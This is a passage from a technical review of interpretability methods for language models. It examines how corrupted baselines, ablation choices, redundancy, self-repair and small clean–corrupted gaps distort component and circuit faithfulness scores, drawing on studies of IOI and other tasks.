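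In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. This kind of redundancy can produce zero scores for components that the model uses.

### OR gates and AND gates

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, two components, A and B, form an OR gate if either one is enough to produce the clean output, and an AND gate if the output needs both. The table compares these gates with a case in which A and B each contribute half of the effect. It gives the change in the logit difference as a fraction of the clean–corrupted gap, so zero always means that the patch didn't change the logit difference.

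| How A and B combine | Restored by denoising A | Lost by noising A | Lost by noising A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Noising A does not change the OR gate's output because B still carries the clean information, so A looks unused even though it can restore the whole effect on its own.

AND gates arise whenever a model combines two pieces of information. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, denoising the head alone does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does restore it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words. Noising either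 component breaks the answer.

A near-zero effect in one direction therefore doesn't show that a component is unused. Running both directions is better, but it can still miss components. Suppose the model gives the right answer if A and B are both clean, or if C and D are both clean. Denoising A does nothing because B is still corrupted, and noising A does nothing because C and D are still clean. The same is true of B, C and D, so none of the four has an effect in either direction, even though the answer depends entirely on them. Finding them requires patching several components at once.

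Wang and colleagues test whether a circuit omits redundant parts by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two logit differences. If the circuit contains only one of two redundant branches, removing that branch disables the circuit but not the model. The IOI circuit matched the model well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the removals that caused the largest mismatch, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A circuit can therefore have a good faithfulness score and still leave out much of what the model can use.

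### Backup heads

In an OR gate, both components can be active all the time. Wang and colleagues found a different arrangement when they disabled all three name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the correct name. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name mover heads, and four of these closely resembled the regular name movers. The regular name movers are the main heads that supply the answer in a normal run, but the 5% drop alone could suggest that they hardly matter.

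To study how this compensation works, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. A head whose contribution went from −2 to −0.5, for example, would have compensated by 1.5 logits. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. They suppress names that the name movers copy, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed. The suppressing heads can thus have negative scores themselves and also push the name movers' measured effect toward zero.

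Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### How much later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the logit of the model's top answer changed. They compared this change with the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit.

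Removing a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers also lose information they might need. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. MLPs in later layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Citing this work, Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% would often still be visible in a patching experiment.

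Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, or 60%. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found partial repair for many heads, but the amount varied too much between heads for a single percentage to describe it.

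Part of the repair, possibly 30%, involves no backup component at all. Just before the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

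$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

In an invented example, the correct token's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. If the ratio is 1.04, the change is 0.60 − 0.52, or +0.08, so removing a helpful head raises the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they set a helpful head in Pythia-160M to zero. The same equation applies to a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit and therefore less affected by the change in scale. With a logit difference of 4, a ratio of 1.04 and the same direct effect, the change is 0.16 −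 0.52, or −0.36.

These measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. The 2025 Pythia-6.9b result suggests that redundancy isn't limited to the IOI task, but it doesn't measure how much a model restores after losing a component.

Repair also varies widely between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda found almost none in some cases, while in others the model restored more than the head's entire direct effect. When the model restores that much, removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit, just as removing a suppressor would. A positive gap on a single prompt therefore can't establish that a head is a suppressor. The evidence that heads 10.7 and 11.10 are suppressors is stronger because their effect recurred across many prompts and matched a separate analysis of what the heads write.

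## Controlled comparisons of the corrupted baseline and the scoring method

A component's score depends on the corrupted baseline as well as on what the component does. Several studies measure this dependence by changing one choice at a time while keeping the model and task fixed. A single change can move a component's score from near zero to large, or make a helpful head look harmful.

### What each baseline removes

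A corrupted baseline removes some of the information in the model's activations and keeps the rest. The table lists the common choices. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What this removes | What this keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the component's output to zero | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
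| Gaussian noise | Adds random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens | Much of the identity of those tokens | The other tokens |
| Token replacement, or resample ablation | Uses activations from a prompt with different key words | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share |
| Mean ablation | Uses the average activation over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
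| Optimal ablation | Uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss | Everything that depends on the input | Whatever the best constant supplies |

Names for ablation methods vary between papers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses "resample ablation" when the activations come from an unrelated prompt and "counterfactual ablation" when they come from the prompt's corrupted counterpart. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for both.

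A component can matter for a task and still score zero if the information it carries is the same in both prompts. In a programming task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never changes the name. Patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. Mean ablation can detect that part because the name varies from pair to pair. In early experiments on weight-sparse transformers, patching made good scores easier to reach but led to less satisfying circuits.

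*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a related point for a simplified model in which the components' contributions add up to one number that decides the answer. Suppose component $i$ has weight $\beta_i$ and takes the value $\alpha_i(x)$ on prompt $x$. Removing it from the run on the corrupted prompt $x_B$ changes the total by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$. Patching in its value from the clean prompt changes the total by $\beta_i\,\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is its clean value minus its corrupted value. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. For example, a component that adds 3 logits on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −3, while one that adds 2 logits on the clean prompt and none on the corrupted prompt has a patching effect of 2 and an ablation effect of 0.

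The choice of replacement value also matters on real tasks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of how to find backup heads, tested four replacement values on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method that disables one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled activations and 0.699 with random values matched to each head's usual mean and spread. The reported uncertainties were at most 0.018, so noise can't explain the gap between zeros and means.

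### Noise against token replacement

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement on factual prompts. For example, token replacement changed "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL five layers at a time.

Zhang and Nanda examined where in the subject's name the model processes the fact. For each combination of corruption and metric, they divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

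| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Three of the four combinations of corruption and metric give the last token the larger share, but noise with the logit difference gives it to the middle tokens. The metric matters more than the corruption. Switching from probability to logit difference divides the ratio of the last token's share to the middle tokens' share by 3.5 under token replacement and by 2.3 under noise. Switching from token replacement to noise divides it by 2.5 with probability and by 1.6 with the logit difference. The logit difference is also less natural under noise because a noised prompt has no answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt.

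The two corruptions also gave different results across layers. With noise, the effects at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as with token replacement, where it was barely visible. On arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the pattern reversed for addition and subtraction, and token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two nearly matched. A fixed factor therefore cannot correct for the choice of corruption.

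Patching several layers together inflates these peaks. With noise corruption, patching five layers at once had 1.75 times the peak effect of patching each layer separately and summing the results. The factor was 1.40 for three layers and 1.59 for ten.

The arithmetic experiments also show how a baseline can affect a score through its denominator. An earlier study used a metric that divides the change in the correct answer's probability by the answer's probability in the corrupted run. Token replacement usually makes this denominator tiny, which magnifies the differences between layers. The probability stays higher with noise, so the magnification is much smaller.

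### Signs that change with the corruption

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". Head 0.10 normally helps with the task by detecting that the name occurs twice. It had a negative effect under noise but not under token replacement, and the effect was strongest when they measured probability or the difference between whole output distributions. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and under noise its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

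The greater-than task gave even less consistent results. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. Token replacement changes 45 to 01. Using token replacement and the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda found five helpful heads and no harmful ones. Using noise, they found five helpful heads and three harmful ones, and only three of the helpful heads were the same as with token replacement. One of the harmful heads, 6.1, counted as helpful when they measured probability instead of the logit difference.

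Some heads stood out under both corruptions and all three metrics, as heads 3.0 and 3.6 did in a task where a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. An earlier analysis had identified these two as the heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt.

Even with token replacement, the result depends on which tokens the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in IOI prompts, they detected only one of the three name mover heads. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three and both negative name movers. But they no longer detected any of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

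This is probably because "Mary" doesn't appear in the prompt with random names. Restoring an S-inhibition head may direct the name movers to the right position, but they would copy the wrong name from it. This resembles the AND gate discussed earlier. So the same head can have a large effect under one corruption and almost none under another, even though both corrupted prompts consist of ordinary words.

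### How much noise

A researcher who uses noise also has to choose its strength. Zhang and Nanda followed an earlier convention and set it to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tried nine strengths between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. At each strength, they searched for a circuit with each of several noise samples, using a gradient-based approximation to patching, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the share of edges two circuits have in common.

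The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise strength of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues conclude that changing the noise changes the experimental question, since different components may carry the effects of small and large disturbances. That would explain why circuits differ between strengths, but not why their overlap varies most near 0.2. The overlap may vary most there because very weak noise almost never disrupts the task and very strong noise almost always does, while noise in between disrupts it only for some samples. Reporting the clean–corrupted gap for every sample would help test this.

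Méloux and colleagues also switched between mean activations and activations from corrupted prompts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, keeping the rest of the search the same. For subject–verb agreement, the choice hardly mattered. One circuit had 24 edges and the other 25, and the reported overlap implies that they shared 24. For the greater-than task, the search found 28 edges with means and 16 with corrupted activations, and the overlap implies that all 16 were among the 28. These two circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this test can't show which is better.

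How the mean is computed can also matter. On IOI, computing means separately for each token position gave a circuit that shared only 2 of 11 edges with the circuit from ordinary means. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, disagreeing with the full model on 82% and 72% of prompts, so the small overlap is less surprising.

### Two corrupted prompts for one question

Wong and colleagues compared two ways of corrupting a multiple-choice question. Suppose option A is "white", which is correct, and option B is "grey". Swapping the symbols gives "(B) white" followed by "(A) grey". Swapping the contents gives "(A) grey" followed by "(B) white". Both swaps change the right answer from A to B, and the two corrupted prompts contain the same two lines in a different order.

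They patched activations at the line break after each option. They matched the lines either by content, putting activations from the clean "white" line into the corrupted "white" line, or by symbol, putting activations from the clean A line into the corrupted A line. They also compared two kinds of patch at that point. One replaced all the activations, and the other changed only the direction that a simple classifier had learned to use to predict whether an option is correct.

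| Patch | Llama-3.2-3B, symbols swapped | Llama-3.2-3B, contents swapped | Qwen3-8B, symbols swapped | Qwen3-8B, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| One direction, matched by symbol | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| All activations, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| All activations, matched by symbol | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

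The near-zero scores in the top row are what one would expect if the direction represents correctness, so they don't mean that it is unimportant. "White" is correct in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so matching by content replaces one signal for "correct" with a similar one. Matching by symbol marks "grey" as correct instead, and the score rises.

Llama's −0.281 is harder to explain. Wong and colleagues report this mean of ratios without their spread, so it could reflect a consistent effect or a few extreme prompts.

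The largest difference between the two corruptions is in the bottom row. Llama scores 0.937 when the symbols move but 0.178 when the contents move. Wong and colleagues suggest that replacing all the activations creates a mismatch with the surrounding text. But in the example above, matching by symbol puts activations for "white" into a line about "grey" under both corruptions, so the mismatch can't fully explain Llama's lower score. Qwen's score rises from 0.717 to 0.910, so which model appears to tolerate this patch better depends on the corruption used.

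### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues ran the most detailed test of scoring choices on a single circuit. They started from the original result for the IOI circuit, which recovered 87% of the logit difference.

They list six choices a researcher has to make: how finely to divide the model into components; whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths; what value to insert; at which token positions to insert it; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

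The table shows what happened when Miller and colleagues changed parts of the original test.

| Change | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Test prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the other name comes first |
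| Use more prompts to compute the means | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |

Edges matter because the circuit consists of particular connections between heads. The original test left whole heads intact, so they could exchange information through connections outside the circuit. Ablating edges removes those connections and follows the hypothesis more closely. The median score was well over 100% with edges at specific token positions, which most closely match the circuit as its discoverers described it.

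A score above 100% is also a failure of faithfulness, because the isolated circuit produces a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model does. The connections left out of the circuit must, on balance, lower that difference. The 87% from the original test came from a larger set of connections than the specified circuit, so it doesn't measure how well that circuit works.

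The difference between ablating with means and with resampled activations was statistically clear for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. The means and the resampled activations both came from prompts with three unrelated names. A single such prompt may push the model towards a particular wrong name, whereas an average mixes the names together. This could also explain why the score kept rising with more prompts in the average. The original study averaged only about seven prompts per sentence template.

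The direction of the test affects what it controls for, although a good circuit should score high either way. If the model runs on the corrupted prompt and the researcher restores the circuit's clean activations, some of the clean signal can still travel through connections outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the proposed connections.

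Under any fixed method, the score also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread, because very high and very low scores can average out to nearly 100%. The most extreme values may occur only because the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

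These results weaken the claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour, but they don't show that its heads are unimportant. The experiments tested how well the whole circuit reproduces the model's output. They didn't repeat the separate experiments that identified what the name movers and other heads do.

Two other circuits were sensitive to the method. The circuit for completing Python documentation scored much better under edge ablation with mean activations than with resampled ones, and its score dropped when Miller and colleagues kept it only at its specified token positions.

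The remaining circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a player is known for. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Inserting activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport instead gave 0%, because these activations point to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with these activations, though it did much better with mean ablation. Its discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so the circuit's failure to work on its own doesn't refute them. But the absence of the behaviour amounts to guessing under mean ablation and to giving a wrong answer under the other baseline.

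### A toy model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One compiled model takes a string of letters and outputs, at every position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, and it doesn't use the first attention layer or the second MLP.

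The disputed part of this model is an edge from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The edge carries information about the tokens and their positions, but the program uses only the positions. These are the same for every string, so inserting activations from another string leaves the position information intact and the output doesn't change. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, and the model can no longer do the task.

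The edge thus belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Neither result is a measurement error, and more data would not remove the difference. The edge should be in the circuit if the task includes finding the position, but it can be left out if the task is only to process the letters, given their positions.

Confusing the two definitions had already affected the evaluation of circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues had tested three methods on this model and on another that reverses a list. They defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, but the methods used resampled activations or approximated them. The methods appeared to miss parts of the circuits. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and changed two of the methods to ablate edges rather than whole components, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

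### Different questions or unnatural states

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit meant to explain both why the model outputs a name and which name it outputs, and mean ablation for a circuit meant to explain only which name. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) builds this into its definitions, which always evaluate a circuit under a stated patching setting.

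The toy model shows that two baselines can give different results because they measure different things, but other differences between baselines may not have this cause. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and noise can push a model away from the activations it normally produces.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem under noise. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". When the second "John" is replaced by "Mary", they attend to "John" in the same way, so the mechanism still works but selects the other name. Under noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally control this choice, recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (a score of 1.04) but less than half of it under noise (0.49).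 Zhang and Nanda attribute the shortfall to other corrupted information that still reaches the name movers.

Token replacement is safer because both prompts are ordinary text, but the patched run's mixture of clean and corrupted activations can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that consist of two numbers and always lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin. One natural activation is at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

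Patched activations outside the normal range aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Whether it does harm also depends on the claim, since a departure that doesn't affect the output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

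To find out which explanation applies, a researcher can start by naming the information that one baseline removes and the other keeps. If the baselines measure different things, varying that information through ordinary prompts should reproduce the disagreement. In the programming example, pairing prompts that use different variable names should make the missing part of the circuit appear under patching. In the toy model, inserting an activation from a different position in the string should have the same effect on the edge. If no natural change to the prompt reproduces the disagreement, unnatural states become a more likely explanation.

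Zero ablation and optimal-constant ablation both remove everything that depends on the input, so any difference between their effects must come from the inserted values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires a larger circuit than mean ablation to maintain good performance. The extra components may supply information that is constant across the task, or the model may need them only because zeros disrupt later layers. Ablating with a mean over ordinary text could help distinguish these explanations, because that mean doesn't reflect what is specific to the task's prompts but is probably less disruptive than zeros. If the extra components are still necessary with this mean, they probably contribute to the task.

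An optimal constant fitted to IOI prompts would work less well for this purpose, because it could itself encode the fact that a name comes next. Repeating an experiment with a different baseline shows whether the result depends on the baseline, but not why. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, re-runs its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked whether Gemma 3's activations still looked normal after patching, steering and noising by comparing them with the original activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of natural activations, 90% of the length ratios fell between 0.90 and 1.11, so the lengths were normal. But the natural similarities mostly fell between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. The activations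 shifted by similar amounts at several token positions, but the intervention had its effect at only one, which is better evidence against a general disruption.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how well such checks work. Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their normal range. Switching the pathways off showed whether an intervention had produced the expected answer through one of them.

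They then tested whether the distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural ones could identify these cases. They measured detection with AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On a task about gendered pronouns, AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so answers produced through the wrong pathway tended to come from activations that were closer to natural ones. AUROC did not exceed 0.62 on any task.

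A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen re-ran each intervention but kept every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts that give the same answer. If much of the logit difference disappears, the result depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better in several cases but was close to chance in others.

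A researcher could apply this test to two baselines that give different scores. If the difference disappears when the later neurons are kept within their normal ranges, unnatural activity probably caused it. If it persists, it becomes more plausible that the baselines measure different things, although an unnatural combination of individually normal values could still be responsible. Liu and Chen's main results concern interventions that produced the expected answer, so researchers would need to check the test on patches with zero or negative scores.

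It is unclear how often the problem occurs in practice. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. That intervention searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the directions known to carry the real signal. It is therefore much more likely to act through an unnatural route than a patch that copies a head's activation from another prompt.

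## Studies of single prompts: why scores spread within one model

Scores can vary greatly between prompts even when the model, baseline and scoring method stay the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher examine this spread one prompt at a time. They trace the most extreme scores to small clean–corrupted gaps rather than to poor circuits. They also find that a model uses different circuits for different sentence patterns, and no change to the formula can remove the spread this causes.

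### A separate circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, which equals the circuit's raw error divided by the size of the gap:

$$U = \left|1 - \text{score}\right| = \frac{|\text{clean} - \text{patched}|}{|\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}|}$$

The experiments tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement. In subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. The metric for this task is the total probability of verbs that fit the clean prompt minus the total probability of verbs that fit the corrupted prompt. The greater-than task also uses probabilities, while IOI uses the logit difference.

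Researchers usually choose a circuit by averaging each edge's importance over many prompts. That circuit may suit some prompts better than others, which would cause scores to spread. To rule out this cause, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, with the same target number of edges, but the spread remained. For one template, "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", they aimed for circuits of 826 edges in GPT-2 small. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20.

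The same prompt's unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model. Wu and colleagues explain that a circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, just as two very different curves can cross at a point. The low value at 31 edges is therefore weak evidence that those edges carry out the task.

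The value of 80 also doesn't show whether the raw error is large. A probability difference lies between −1 and 1, so the clean and patched values can differ by at most 2. If the raw error is 80 times the gap, the gap is at most 2/80, or 0.025. The raw error would be only 0.08 with a gap of 0.001, but 0.8 with a gap of 0.01.

To reduce the noise from coincidental matches, Wu and colleagues give each circuit size the highest unfaithfulness they found at that size or any larger one. They call this pessimistic unfaithfulness. By this measure the 31-edge circuit scores about 80 instead of 0.267.

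### Two correlations that point to the denominator

High unfaithfulness can come from a large raw error or a small gap. Wu and colleagues separated these causes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Pessimistic unfaithfulness correlated negatively with the size of the gap, so prompts with smaller gaps tended to have worse scores. The raw error, with the same pessimistic adjustment, correlated positively with the size of the gap, so these prompts also tended to have smaller errors.

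Poor circuits can't explain this combination, because they would produce large raw errors on the prompts with bad scores. In an invented example, one prompt has a gap of 0.5 and a raw error of 0.05, so its unfaithfulness is 0.1. Another has a gap of 0.01 and a raw error of 0.02, so its unfaithfulness is 2, which is 20 times as high even though its raw error is less than half as large.

The correlations generally held for both models, all three tasks and a range of circuit sizes. They also held without the pessimistic adjustment, though with more noise. Many individual correlations were not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates whose circuits soon match the model on every prompt, leaving little variation to explain. On greater-than, the raw error first rose with the gap and then fell, so Wu and colleagues left out prompts beyond the first 70% of each template's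 range of gaps. Leaving these prompts out makes the positive correlation less general, but it isn't evidence that small-gap prompts have unusually large errors.

Two of the tasks use probabilities, which leaves some doubt about their results. If the model gives every verb a low probability after a prompt, the gap and the raw error will both be small, even if the circuit greatly changes the balance between singular and plural verbs. The IOI results don't have this problem because they use logits.

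### Selective contribution scaling

Unfaithfulness rises on small-gap prompts because the raw error shrinks more slowly than the gap does, which Wu and colleagues attribute to what they call selective contribution scaling. If the error shrank in proportion to the gap, unfaithfulness would be the same on every prompt.

Their account starts from how they score edges. They shift the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in 200 small steps. At each step they multiply the change in an edge's activation by the metric's sensitivity to that activation. The sum of these products is the edge's contribution to the gap. If a set of edges carries everything that reaches the output, its contributions add up to the whole gap.

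When a prompt has a larger gap, some of its edges must therefore contribute more. Wu and colleagues found that most of the increase comes from edges that are already strong, while weak edges contribute only slightly more. The table shows an invented example with four edges, their contributions in logits, and a circuit that contains the two strongest.

| | Large-gap prompt | Small-gap prompt |
|---|---|---|
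| Edge 1, in the circuit | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Edge 2, in the circuit | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Edge 3, outside the circuit | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Edge 4, outside the circuit | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Raw error | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Edge 1 loses five-sixths of its contribution between the first prompt and the second, but edge 4 loses less than half, so the missing edges account for a larger share of the second prompt's smaller gap. The raw error falls from 1.0 to 0.6, but unfaithfulness doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Unfaithfulness would have stayed at 0.2 if all four contributions had shrunk by the same factor.

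To look for this pattern in real prompts, Wu and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute size of their contributions and convert these sizes into shares of the total. With $u_\ell$ as the share of the edge at rank $\ell$, they calculate

$$\mu = \sum_\ell \ell\, u_\ell$$

$\mu$ is the average edge rank, weighted by each edge's share of the effect, and it is higher when the effect is spread over more edges. In the table it is 1.68 for the large-gap prompt and 2.23 for the small-gap prompt. In the real data, prompts with smaller gaps also had higher $\mu$. Prompts with higher $\mu$ had a smaller share of the total effect inside the circuit, and a smaller share went with higher unfaithfulness.

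The main finding is that small gaps go with a wider spread over edges, since the later steps are what one would expect from a circuit made of the strongest edges. The term "selective contribution scaling" mostly describes this connection rather than explaining it. Wu and colleagues compare it to sparse coding in neuroscience, where a stimulus strongly activates a few specialised cells and barely affects the rest. Their evidence is a set of correlations and a close look at one pair of prompts, so it doesn't establish why the strong edges respond this way.

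The pattern also can't produce an unfaithfulness of 80 by itself. Every contribution in the table is positive, so leaving out edges can't cause an error larger than the gap, and unfaithfulness can't exceed 1. Much higher values are possible if large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the full model. For example, with contributions of +2.0 and −1.9, the gap is 0.1, and a circuit without the negative edge has an unfaithfulness of 19. Interactions between patched and unpatched activations could also cause large errors. The measure $\mu$ can't detect cancellation because it uses absolute sizes.

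Wu and colleagues studied whole circuits, but the same pattern would affect the scores of single components. In the table, edge 1 supplies 60% of the large gap and 33% of the small one. Averaging these percentages gives a mean of ratios of 0.47, compared with a ratio of means of 0.54. Edge 4 supplies 8% and 17%, so its mean of ratios is 0.12, compared with a ratio of means of 0.10. The mean of ratios would thus make strong components look weaker and weak components look stronger.

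### Is the spread harmless?

Miller and colleagues concluded from the spread they found on IOI that such a circuit is at least partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones. This is more worrying than the view of Wu and colleagues, who call the spread "largely benign".

These interpretations predict different raw effects. If small gaps cause the spread, the circuit's output should be close to the full model's even on prompts with extreme scores. If the circuit's overshoots offset its failures, its logit difference should be well above the model's on some prompts and well below it on others, including prompts with ordinary gaps.

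The two correlations support Wu and colleagues on the extreme scores, but they don't show that the circuits work well on ordinary prompts. A rank correlation depends on the order of the errors, not their size, and an absolute error doesn't distinguish overshooting from falling short. The positive correlation also means that the largest raw errors tend to occur on prompts with large gaps, where dividing by the gap makes them less visible. Plotting the signed raw error against the gap would show whether large overshoots and shortfalls balance out.

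Small denominators also poorly explain why the middle half of Miller and colleagues' scores spans up to 50 percentage points, since a few extreme values hardly affect that range. At GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 points correspond to about 1.8 logits, a substantial difference in output.

The two studies also tested different kinds of circuit. The IOI circuit that Miller and colleagues tested had to work for 15 sentence templates and two orders of names. Wu and colleagues fitted their circuits to single prompts, or to many prompts with the same template. So small gaps could cause the extreme scores while real failures cause much of the ordinary spread in the IOI results. The evidence about small gaps is also limited to two models with fewer than 200 million parameters, short templated prompts, and circuits found with one gradient-based method.

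Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means for scoring a whole data set, partly because it matches how most methods find circuits. These methods average each edge's score over the prompts, which amounts to searching for a circuit that accounts for the sum of all the gaps. The ratio of means measures how much of that sum the circuit recovers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a search could instead divide each prompt's metric by its own gap first, which would fit the mean of ratios better.

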